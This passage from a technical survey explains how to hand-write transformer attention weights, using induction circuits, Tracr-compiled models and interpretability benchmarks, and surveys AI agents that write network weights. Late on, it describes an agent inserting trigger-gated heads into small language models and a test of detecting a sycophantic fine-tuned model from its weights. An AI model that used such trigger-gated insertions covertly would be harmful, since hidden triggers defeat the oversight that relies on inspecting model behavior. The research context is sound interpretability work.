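$$W_Q^1 = c\sqrt{d_h}\begin{pmatrix} 0\\S\\0\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\I\\0\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V^1 = \begin{pmatrix} I\\0\\0\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&I&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$S$ is the shifted identity matrix from the earlier previous-token head, now 5 × 5. An induction head in layer 2 takes its query from the token code and its key from the scratch space:

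$$W_Q^2 = c\sqrt{d_h}\begin{pmatrix} I\\0\\0\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\0\\I\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V^2 = \begin{pmatrix} I\\0\\0\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&I \end{pmatrix}$$

The two heads share no weights. They are connected only because $W_O^1$ writes to the places that $W_K^2$ reads. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the output of one head goes into the keys of another. Writing $a^1_{jm}$ for the previous-token head's attention from position $j$ to position $m$, the induction head's score is

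$$s_{ij} = c \sum_{m \le j} a^1_{jm}\,[\,t_m = t_i\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the tokens at $m$ and $i$ are the same and 0 otherwise. If the previous-token head works properly, only $m = j-1$ counts, and the score is $c$ when the token before $j$ matches the current one.

Yang and colleagues build induction in the same way, but their printed recipe swaps the query and key labels. Followed literally, it would give the last token of "A B C A" the query C, because C comes before it. The head would then attend to C and predict it.

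### Running "A B C A"

With $c = 12$, the same weights give these results at the last token, with and without a start token:

| | BOS | A | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No start token:** scratch space | – | A | A | B | C |
| score | – | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| attention | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Start token:** scratch space | BOS | BOS | A | B | C |
| score | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
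| attention | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without a start token, the first A has no predecessor and can attend only to itself, so its own code is stored in its scratch space. The induction head therefore treats it as a token that follows an A and gives it almost the same score as B. The prediction is split between A at 0.50002 and B at 0.49998. A is slightly higher because the previous-token head puts slightly less than all of B's attention on the first A.

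With a start token, the first A stores BOS, and B is the only token with an A in its scratch space. B receives 99.998% of the attention, so the model predicts it.

The fault appears only when the current token is the same as the first token of the input. On "A B C B", the model correctly predicts C even without a start token. A test on long random sequences from a large vocabulary could therefore easily miss the fault. Yang and colleagues avoid it without a start token by making the previous-token operation return zeros at the first position, but this requires feed-forward layers.

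The start token can also serve as a default when nothing matches. In "BOS A B C", no token follows an earlier C, so all four scores are 0 and the head averages the whole input. As in the section on queries and keys, we can give BOS a score of $c/2$. This default key must come from the token code, because BOS appears in both its own scratch space and that of the token after it. If the key came from the scratch space, BOS and A would both score 6, and A would get half the attention. Reading it from the token code puts 99.3% of the attention on BOS. If the BOS row of $W_V^2$ is also set to zero, the head writes almost nothing. According to Elhage and colleagues, trained induction heads also attend to the start token and do nothing when there is no earlier copy.

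If the current token has several earlier copies, the tokens after them share the attention. For example, if we extend the position code to six places, the model predicts B and C equally at the end of "BOS A B A C A". Each token's share of the prediction is the fraction of times it followed the current token. In the task that Sanford and colleagues define, only the latest copy counts, so the model needs the tie-breaking term described earlier.

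The code below runs the circuit without the default for BOS. It uses the combined QK and OV matrices, which makes it shorter.

```python
import numpy as np

c = 12
tok, pos, scr, pred = slice(0, 4), slice(4, 9), slice(9, 13), slice(13, 17)

def block(rows, cols, m):
    M = np.zeros((17, 17))
    M[rows, cols] = m
    return M

QK1 = block(pos, pos, c * np.eye(5, k=-1))   # attend one step back
OV1 = block(tok, scr, np.eye(4))             # copy token to scratch
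QK2 = block(tok, scr, c * np.eye(4))         # match token with scratch
OV2 = block(tok, pred, np.eye(4))            # copy token to prediction

def head(x, QK, OV):
    a = x @ QK @ x.T
    a[np.triu_indices(len(x), 1)] = -np.inf
    a = np.exp(a - a.max(axis=1, keepdims=True))
    a /= a.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
    return a, a @ x @ OV

def run(tokens, first=1):                    # first=0 zeroes head 1
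    x = np.zeros((len(tokens), 17))
    x[:, tok] = np.eye(4)[tokens]
    x[:, pos] = np.eye(5)[:len(tokens)]
    x = x + first * head(x, QK1, OV1)[1]
    a, out = head(x, QK2, OV2)
    return a[-1], out[-1, pred]

print(run([0, 1, 2, 3, 1]))                  # BOS A B C A
print(run([1, 2, 3, 1]))                     # A B C A
print(run([0, 1, 2, 3, 1], first=0))
```

### What the induction head does without its partner

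Setting $W_O^1$ to zero leaves the scratch space empty. The induction head's keys are then all zero, so every score is 0. On "BOS A B C A", the head attends equally to all five tokens and writes their average, which is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others. Without the start token, the average is 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. The model predicts A in both cases because A appears most often.

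Not one weight of the induction head has changed. Other partners give it yet other functions:

| Layer-1 head attends to | Induction head attends to | Prediction for "BOS A B C A" |
|---|---|---|
| the previous token | B | B |
| the token two back | C | C |
| its own position | both A's | A |
| nothing (zeroed) | every token equally | A, with a weight of 0.4 |

$W_Q^2$ and $W_K^2$ only specify that the current token's code should match whatever is in the scratch space. The layer-1 head determines what a match means. Isolating a head by zeroing all the others worked well in a one-layer model, but it would give the wrong answer here because the induction head would look like a head that averages.

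The previous-token head is just as easy to misjudge. It writes nothing that the unembedding reads, so measuring its direct effect on the logits would suggest that it does nothing. A trained two-layer model gave a similar result in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), where cutting the direct path from the layer-1 heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

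Elhage and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a useful test for methods that use gradients to find which tokens matter. In the model above, replacing the A before B with a C lowers the attention weight on B from almost 1 to 0.2, but a gradient would make that A look unimportant. This is because once the head puts nearly all its attention on B, a small change in B's score has almost no effect. Raising the score by 0.1 changes the weight on B by about 0.000002.

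### Other ways to write the previous-token head

The circuit doesn't need position codes in the residual stream. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers can do induction using ALiBi, which lowers each attention score by a fixed amount $p$ per token of distance. The previous-token head has $W_Q = W_K = 0$, so the distance penalty alone determines its scores.

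The construction also changes the mask so that a token can't attend to itself, which makes the previous token the closest one available. Each step further back multiplies the weight by $e^{-p}$, so the previous token gets at least $1 - e^{-p}$ of the attention. For $p = 5$, that is at least 99.3% at any input length. The theorem's error bound has the same form, a constant times $e^{-p}$. The layer-2 head needs no position information, because it only compares content.

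The circuit can match more than one token if its layer-1 heads attend to several tokens. Suppose it should predict B only after "X A", not after every A. In *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), one layer-1 head attends to the current token and those just before it, with weights that triple at each step back (1 : 3 : 9 and so on). The unequal weights preserve the order: "X A" becomes three quarters X and one quarter A, while "A X" becomes three quarters A and one quarter X. Another layer-1 head stores the same kind of mixture for the tokens that precede each position. The layer-2 head then attends to positions where the two mixtures match.

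The paper also proves that one head per layer is enough for contexts of any length, whereas earlier constructions needed either a third layer or more heads for longer contexts. Unlike the circuit above, these models rely on feed-forward layers and layer normalization.

### Copying positions instead of tokens

The exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread include another design, called pointer arithmetic. The layer-1 head records the earlier A's position at the last A, instead of recording at B that it follows an A. The layer-2 head then attends to the position right after the earlier A.

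The layer-1 head matches content and has a penalty $\beta$ on its own position, exactly as in the section on queries and keys. Its value and output matrices copy the position code of the token it attends to into the scratch space, which now needs five places. The layer-2 head turns that code into a query:

$$W_Q^2 = c\sqrt{d_h}\begin{pmatrix} 0\\0\\S^\top\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\I\\0\\0 \end{pmatrix}$$

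$S$ moved a position code one step back, so its transpose moves the code one step forward. This is Q-composition because the layer-1 head's output goes into the queries.

On "A B C A" with $c = 12$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the last token gives 99.8% of its layer-1 attention to the first A and stores "position 1". The layer-2 query then becomes "position 2". Position 2 scores 11.97 and the other positions score almost 0, so the model predicts B. This design needs no start token because the first A never has to store a predecessor.

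When the current token has no earlier copy, as at the end of "A B C", the layer-1 head attends to the current position instead. The query then points to position 4, which the mask hides. The visible tokens all score close to 0, so the second head averages them.

With sine and cosine position codes, several earlier copies of a token cause a more serious problem. Suppose A has occurred at positions 2 and 10, and the position code is a single clock hand that turns by 0.1 radians per token. The layer-1 head averages the two directions, and the result points to position 6. One step forward is position 7, which may be unrelated to either A. One-hot position codes avoid this because the average still contains both positions separately.

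This design does not work with rotary position embedding because the values contain no position code to copy. It also does not work in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, which add position information only when computing queries and keys. For such models, the exercises use the previous-token design, which needs position only to decide where to attend. An additional layer could recover some position information, since a head with uniform attention gives BOS a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$ and could write that number to the stream, but a two-layer model has no layer left for this step.

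### A virtual head that looks two tokens back

In both circuits, the layer-1 head affects where the layer-2 head attends. A layer-1 head can instead affect only what the layer-2 head copies, which is called V-composition. The first Transformer Circuits Thread exercise uses V-composition with two previous-token heads of width 4, one in each layer.

The layer-1 head copies places 0–3 of the previous token into places 8–11, using the matrices from the section on values and outputs. The layer-2 head copies three more places of the previous token, and one place that the layer-1 head has filled. In blocks of four places, one solution is

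$$W_V^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\D\\E\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&I \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $D$ is the 4 × 4 identity matrix with its last 1 changed to 0, and $E$ is a 4 × 4 matrix of zeros except for a 1 in the top right corner. $D$ copies places 4–6 of the previous token into places 12–14, and $E$ copies the previous token's place 8 into place 15. That place 8 already holds the number from place 0 of the token before it, so place 15 ends up with a number from two tokens back, although neither head attends that far.

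Elhage and colleagues call such a combination a virtual attention head. It has its own OV matrix, the product of the two heads' OV matrices, which here contains a single 1 in row 0 and column 15. Its attention pattern is the product of their patterns. For four tokens and perfectly sharp attention, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

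The third token attends to the first, and the fourth to the second. The first two rows show the start-token fault again because neither token has anything two places back. In an induction circuit, we can't multiply the attention patterns like this because the layer-1 head changes the layer-2 pattern.

Together the two heads can copy eight numbers, four each. Seven come from one token back, and one comes from two tokens back through the virtual head. The virtual head therefore uses an eighth of the combined capacity, all of it from the layer-2 head. It takes no capacity from the layer-1 head, because the number that head passes on is also an ordinary copy from the previous token.

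A head dedicated to looking two tokens back would use all four of its numbers for that purpose. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. Virtual heads are also numerous. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 24 ordinary heads but 144 possible pairs. However, when Elhage and colleagues removed the contribution of all the virtual heads at once in their two-layer model, its predictions changed only slightly. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

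## Generating head weights from programs, and using them to test interpretability tools

The induction circuit required eight hand-written matrices and a plan for what each part of the stream should hold. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler, built at Google DeepMind, that instead generates the weights of a working transformer from a short program. Because the program fixes the mechanism in advance, researchers can run an interpretability tool on the compiled model and check whether the tool's output is correct.

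### How a program becomes a head

Tracr compiles RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", `tokens` holds h, e, l, l, o and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Operations that work on each position separately, such as multiplying every index by 3, become feed-forward layers. `select` and `aggregate` move information between positions and together become an attention head.

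`select` takes a key variable, a query variable and a condition, and marks the pairs of positions that meet the condition. `aggregate` averages a third variable over the marked positions. Suppose the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 0, 2, and the condition is that the key is smaller than the query. Averaging the values 10, 20 and 30 then gives

$$\text{aggregate}\left(\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&1&0 \end{pmatrix},\ (10, 20, 30)\right) = (10, 0, 15)$$

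Each row of the matrix belongs to one query. The query 2 is larger than the keys 0 and 1, so the last output is the average of 10 and 20. The query 0 isn't larger than any key, so RASP outputs 0. A softmax head always has to attend to something, so Tracr requires a start token as the default, as the hand-written heads above do.

The compiler turns each selector into a QK matrix and the matching `aggregate` into an OV matrix, so a RASP program already separates where a head attends from what it writes.

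### Three lines of code

The main example of Lindner and colleagues computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```python
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For "x a c x", the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first works out which variables depend on which, and which values each can take. It then gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of one-hot codes for the token and position, plus a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

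A feed-forward layer computes the first line by writing a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x". The other two lines become one head. For its QK matrix, Tracr enters a 1 for every pair of position codes where the key's index is no larger than the query's. It also enters 1/2 where the constant 1 meets the start token's code, so every query gives the start token half the score of a match. Finally, it multiplies the whole matrix by 100. With the start token in the first column, the four tokens of "x a c x" have these scores (after the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$):

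$$100\begin{pmatrix} 1/2&1&0&0&0\\1/2&1&1&0&0\\1/2&1&1&1&0\\1/2&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The condition `<=` acts as a causal mask, because Tracr's heads can attend in both directions by default. In the last row, four tokens score 100 and the start token scores 50, so each of the four gets a quarter of the attention and the start token gets practically none. The OV matrix contains a single 1, in the row for `is_x` and the column for `frac_prevs`. At the last token, the head averages the values 1, 0, 0 and 1 and writes 1/2.

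For four positions, the QK matrix has rank 5 (four for the position codes and one for the start token), so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ need at least five columns. $W_V$ and $W_O$ need a width of only 1.

Counting takes an extra step because a head can only average. To count $w$ matching positions, Tracr gives the start token the same attention score as a match, and sets its value to 1 and all other values to 0. The head then outputs the start token's share of the attention, $x = 1/(1+w)$, and a feed-forward layer recovers the count by computing $1/x - 1$. With three matches, the head outputs 0.25 and the layer converts it to 3. Tracr's sorting program uses this method to find each number's place in the sorted order.

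### Why "and" fits in a head but "or" doesn't

RASP lets a programmer join two selectors with "and" or "or". For "and", one can add the two QK matrices. Before scaling, a token that meets both conditions then scores 2, and any other token scores at most 1. If the start token scores 1.5, it receives the attention whenever no token meets both conditions.

The same sum does not work for "or", even with a lower score for the start token. A token that meets both conditions scores 2, and a token that meets only one scores 1. After multiplication by 100, the token that meets both takes all the attention, whereas RASP would weight the two equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the variables occupy separate parts of the stream, no QK matrix can implement "or" except for very restricted conditions.

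Tracr accepts only selectors that compare one query variable with one key variable. A programmer can get around this by first combining variables into pairs in a feed-forward layer, but the pairs take up many more dimensions. Two variables with ten values each need 20 dimensions separately and 100 as a pair.

### Marking a tool's output

A circuit discovery tool tries to find the components that a model uses for a task. For the "x" program, it should return one feed-forward layer and one head. The model also contains an attention layer before them and a feed-forward layer after them, because Tracr always alternates the two kinds and starts with attention. Both extra layers do nothing, so a tool that includes either one is wrong.

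Compiled models can also show how someone might misread a correct result. Probing, a common technique, trains a simple classifier to predict a feature from the stream. A probe for "this token is x" would succeed before the first layer, because the token code already contains that information. Someone who concluded from this that the model computes `is_x` at that point would place the computation one layer too early.

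A fair test of interpretability tools needs many models, but RASP programs are slow to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 of them with their compiled weights. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. GPT-4 produced 49 correct programs, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand. In a separate test on 101 of the tasks, given 20 examples and five attempts at each task, GPT-4-turbo solved 57 (56%) in RASP and 96% in Python.

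### The case against compiled models

An interpretability tool that works on compiled models can still fail on trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in Tracr's models are zero and that no two features overlap. Trained networks often store more features than their residual stream has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

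A crude tool that lists which places in the stream change after each layer would find both computed variables in the "x" program. The same list would be useless on a trained network, whose features lie along arbitrary directions. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the compiled model's stream, which would make this tool fail without changing the model's behavior. Even after rotation, compiled models would differ from trained ones in a deeper way, because a RASP selector either includes a position or doesn't, while heads in trained language models often make several possible next tokens somewhat more or less likely.

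Thurnherr and Scheurer accept that a method that works on Tracr's models may not work on trained ones, but they argue that failure on Tracr's models does count against a method, because one that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret these simpler ones. They conclude that compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. I think Lindner and colleagues are right to be more cautious.

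They note that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. For example, a method for separating overlapping features has nothing to separate in the "x" program. They treat passing tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

### Squeezing a compiled model

One response is to make compiled models messier. Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ that compresses a compiled model's residual stream from $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$. Each layer writes to the smaller stream through $W$ and reads from it through $W^\top$, and all other weights stay frozen. They trained $W$ so that the compressed model matches the original's final output and the output of each layer.

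The "x" program shrank from 14 dimensions to six with no real loss in performance. With eight dimensions, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the code for the token "x" mostly stayed in separate dimensions. The codes for the other letters disappeared, since the program doesn't need them, and the position codes overlapped. The compression therefore produces superposition in a model whose features are all known.

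The compressed version of the sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiled model stores each number's target position as a one-hot code, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. The original program was therefore no longer an exact answer key for the compressed model, even though training had changed only one matrix. Gupta and colleagues add that compression keeps the model's structure, so components that were entirely zero remain in it.

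### Training a model to keep a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train transformers from scratch, but force them to use a prescribed circuit. Their InterpBench collection has 86 models, of which 85 follow Tracr circuits (59 of them from TracrBench). The other follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

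The training relies on swapping activations between inputs. For example, if we run the "x" program on "a a a" but insert `is_x` from "x x x", the output changes from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1. The new transformer has a component assigned to `is_x`, and swapping that component's activations should change the output in the same way. Training penalizes any difference between the transformer's output and the program's.

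In an earlier version of this method, components outside the circuit could also influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap those components' activations too and penalize any change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data. The models have up to four heads per layer, so some heads are not part of the circuit, and a good interpretability tool should leave them out.

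InterpBench checked how realistic its models were using ACDC, a circuit discovery tool that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, it measured accuracy after removing the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. The results for InterpBench models were closer to those for normally trained models than the results for Tracr models were.

They then compared five tools on the benchmark. ACDC clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). This comparison had been much less clear in earlier work. Edge attribution patching, which estimates a connection's importance from gradients, did poorly. A variant with integrated gradients, which combines gradients from several points between two inputs, came close to ACDC. The induction circuit above shows one way plain gradients can mislead.

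InterpBench answers much of the objection about sparse weights, but its ground truth is less detailed than Tracr's. It specifies which variable each head or feed-forward layer carries, while gradient descent chooses the QK and OV matrices inside each head. A researcher can therefore use it to check whether a tool finds the right head, but not whether a detailed account of how that head works is correct. Each model also performs only one task, which Gupta and colleagues say leaves too few features to show superposition. The training guarantees nothing about inputs outside that task.

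In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the same training method to test congruity, a measure that estimates whether two models use the same algorithm without needing to identify that algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four programs sort the numbers first, and two count them to find duplicates. They then trained 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate.

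To compare models A and B, the method generates a variant of A and checks whether A's internal vectors are closer to the variant's or to B's. If A and B share an algorithm, each should be closer about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0. Average congruity was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs and 0.43 among the four sorting programs, so the measure also detected partial similarity.

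However, the variants of each program share a prescribed circuit, which may make them more alike than independently trained models that use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but those came from human analysis and are a less certain ground truth than a program.

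### From weights back to code

Tracr compiles code into weights. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen built on it to do the reverse, learning transformer programs from data. They constrained the network during training so that a person could read it as a program afterwards.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a decompiler network to recover RASP code from a transformer's weight matrices. For training data, they generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each with Tracr. On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs did the same thing as the original. For example, one output used the absolute value of a count where the original replaced negative numbers with 0, which makes no difference because counts are never negative.

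The realism objection fully applies here, as Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge. Their decompiler has been trained and tested only on compiled weights, and it has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles. Even a correct output can take a person minutes to understand.

*Weight Oracles* (2026) instead uses small trained transformers with residual streams of 8 or 16 numbers. It trains a language model to calculate what such a transformer will compute, given its weights. When the language model calculated a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45% because it had learned to copy from the input and ignore the weight matrices. Splitting the calculation into steps raised accuracy to 99.0% on transformers it hadn't seen. This shows that a language model can use raw weights correctly, but simulating a head is still far from explaining it.

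### AI agents as authors

For people who write weights themselves, Yang and colleagues also give recipes for feed-forward layers and specify which constructions are exact. For example, "if" statements and any function of true-or-false inputs are exact, while multiplication is approximate. In 2026, AI models began to write weights too. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a single reply and without running any code, had written a network of 20,486 weights that plays the video game Breakout.

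*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report. They are ordinary feed-forward networks with no attention heads, but they work much like Tracr's output. In the original network, only 815 weights are non-zero, and the units behave like switches.

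The Turing researchers asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of these networks into Python. Each could analyze the weights with code but could not run the network. Both translations produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also matched Astra's own description of its design, in which two units track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land.

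Results were much weaker on trained networks. When the researchers designed three new games and trained networks on them, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. The realism objection predicts this pattern, although the tasks weren't identical, so the comparison isn't clean. Writing weights also worked less well without a simple program to translate. Astra's networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, while comparing each image with an average image of each digit gave 82%.

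Astra had some success with heads in trained transformers. According to Goworek and colleagues, Takehi's team found that Astra multiplied weight matrices together to identify heads that copy earlier text, as Elhage and colleagues had done, without being prompted to use that method. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a test where Astra had to tell which of two fine-tuned language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. It failed all four times using the weights alone, but got all three pairs right once it could read attention patterns on prompts it had written.

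### Agent-written heads inside language models

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 add new attention heads and feed-forward units to two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. A gate multiplies the output of nearly every added group and is exactly zero unless the stream contains a particular trigger. On other text, the gated heads contribute nothing, as if $W_O$ were zero.

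The agent could run the models only on multiplication problems of up to six digits, but models with the components it added scored 100.0% on problems of 13 to 20 digits. Models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method, scored at most 0.5% with the same budget. One set of added components has 100 heads and 6,252 feed-forward units. In most tasks the agent worked from a manual that recorded successful designs, but in two it had to design the circuit itself. Five of the 50 sessions in this stage ran out of time without producing anything.

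An earlier stage, on addition, shows why it helps to know the mechanism. All ten agent-written implementations of addition scored 100% on sums of up to 30 digits. However, the agents reported that carrying can fail when too many consecutive columns have digits that add up to 9, with a limit of five to eight columns depending on the session. Random test problems rarely contain such a run, so the score doesn't reveal the fault.

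An audit traced every weight in 55 sessions back to the code that computed it. Someone with that code can see why a weight has its value, although in 21 sessions a small numerical search set some of the constants. The audit didn't test whether a reader could work out what a head does from its matrices alone, which would be far harder with 100 heads than in the two-head circuit above.

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes smaller changes that are easier to explain. A language model writes a program that inspects a trained network and calculates new weights for it. One transformer could follow the command "jump" only on its own, not within longer commands. The program moved the embedding of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run" and added an output for the new action, which raised accuracy on the longer commands from 0% to 99.8%. It changed 257 weights, none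 of them in the attention heads. Another program edited attention values to teach "around right" to a transformer that had learned "around" only with "left", and accuracy rose from 17.6% to 89.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether edits to image models carry over to independently trained networks of the same design. Copying the changed numbers gave almost no benefit, but rerunning the programs on the new networks kept 83–110% of the original gains on average. Independently trained networks can represent similar features in different coordinates, so the same numbers have different effects in each, whereas the program measures each network before editing it.

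Language models may not write attention heads at all if they are free to choose another design. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three language models to build models that answer four-option science questions. All three wrote plain-text facts and compiled them into a sparse table, with a fixed procedure for looking up the best match. Claude Opus 5.5's first table scored 50.8%, while the small transformers it wrote averaged 36.1%. Pretrained models scored much higher, with the best reaching 82.1% after fine-tuning.

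The tables are also easier to correct. Deleting one written line changed about one answer in the 3,530-question test. When Claude wrote the same facts into a transformer, the model did worse than a keyword search of the original sentences, and editing one fact could change unrelated answers. Ok and Lee attribute the poor accuracy to interference between overlapping keys, which one-hot codes avoid in a hand-written head.

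## How hand-written solutions compare with trained ones

Hand-written weights that solve a task prove that the architecture can represent a solution, but not that training can find one. Gradient descent may find different weights or none that work. When hand-written and trained weights both solve the same task, we can compare their QK and OV matrices. The matrices are nearly identical in some comparisons, but in others the circuits have little in common beyond their first head.

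### A head that training reproduces

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) wrote an attention head by hand and then found almost the same head by training. The task is linear regression. Each input has ten example tokens, each holding ten numbers $x_j$ and an answer $y_j$ that a hidden linear rule computes from them. A final query token holds new numbers $x$ and a 0 in place of the answer, which the model must predict. The rule changes with every input, so the weights can't store it.

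A standard way to learn such a rule is gradient descent on the squared error. Starting from a rule that always answers 0, one step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ examples gives the prediction

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} (x\, x_j^\top)\, y_j$$

This is an attention head without softmax, in which $x x_j^\top$ is the score and $y_j$ is the value. If the stream has one block for the numbers and another for the answer, the matrices are

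$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

(The original version writes the negative of the prediction and flips the sign at the end.) For example, suppose the hidden rule is "twice the first number plus the second", and the examples are $(1,0)$ with answer 2 and $(0,1)$ with answer 1. For the query $(1,1)$, the head outputs 1.5 with a learning rate of 1 and the correct answer, 3, with a learning rate of 2.

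Von Oswald and colleagues trained a head of this kind from random weights and compared it with the hand-written head, whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the two heads made almost the same predictions. Their errors also grew in the same way on inputs larger than any in training, which would be unlikely if the trained head used a different method that happened to agree on familiar inputs.

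The weights matched too. Without softmax, doubling the QK matrix and halving the OV matrix leaves the head's output unchanged, so the researchers first rescaled the trained matrices to remove this freedom. They then averaged the trained and hand-written matrices entry by entry. The averaged head had the same loss as both originals, whereas averaging two heads that work differently would probably have raised the loss.

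### Where the match weakens

Stacking the hand-written head gives one gradient step per layer, and trained stacks did better than that. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them by adding a second operation to each layer, which replaces each $x_j$ with

$$x_j\,(I - \gamma X^\top X)$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that later steps can learn all directions at a more even speed. The researchers had not planned this operation, so here the trained model taught them how to improve the hand-written one.

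In a two-layer model that uses the same weights twice, the trained and improved hand-written matrices could again be averaged without loss. With five layers with separate weights, the two models still behaved almost identically once the researchers had fitted a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, but averaging the weights worked only for some random initializations. Deeper models have more ways to write the same computation, so averaging may have failed only because the simple rescaling didn't align the two sets of weights.

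Softmax causes a more basic mismatch because its weights are never negative, while the formula above gives a negative weight whenever an example and the query point in roughly opposite directions. A single softmax head couldn't match the performance of one gradient step. After some changes to the architecture, softmax models learned the task well and resembled the construction, though less closely than models without softmax.

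The token format also helped the hand-written design, because each token already contained both $x_j$ and $y_j$. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model took about ten times as long to train. Just before its loss dropped, each token's first-layer output came to depend strongly on the next token, which suggests that the first layer had learned to join each pair. The second layer then did one gradient step. This resembles the induction circuit, where the first layer also joins neighbouring tokens.

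### A clean copy of a trained head

In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) trained a head first and then wrote a clean version of what they found. The model has one layer with one head and no feed-forward layer. It receives a two-word command such as "red cylinder" and a grid of 36 cells that contain objects, and it must pick the cell that fits. It scored 100% even on combinations of color and shape held out of training.

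To interpret the head, Sikarwar and colleagues calculated a matrix of query-key dot products for every pair of vocabulary items. The dot product of a grid object and a command word is large if the object has the attribute the word names. A red cylinder has large dot products with both "red" and "cylinder", while a red circle has a large one only with "red". They then wrote a simpler matrix with the same pattern, and their constructions also reached perfect accuracy on every test set.

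A hand-written copy of trained weights is bound to resemble them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than that of von Oswald and colleagues, who wrote their head before looking at trained weights. The agreement does show that the irregular details left out of the copy aren't needed for the right answer.

The task also shows why a habit from hand-written heads can be unhelpful. In a simplified version, let every match score $c$ and every other pair score 0, and let only the command words have a value, which is 1. Each grid cell attends to all 38 tokens, and the model picks the cell with the largest output:

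| Score of a match | Red cylinder (two matches) | Red circle (one match) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.369 | 0.158 |
| 12 | 0.99989 | 0.99978 | 0.00011 |

With a score of 12, which worked well for the induction circuit, a single match takes nearly all the attention, so a second match adds almost nothing. The model still picks the right cell, but by a small margin. Here a head should spread some of its attention over irrelevant cells.

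### How much the simple induction circuit explains

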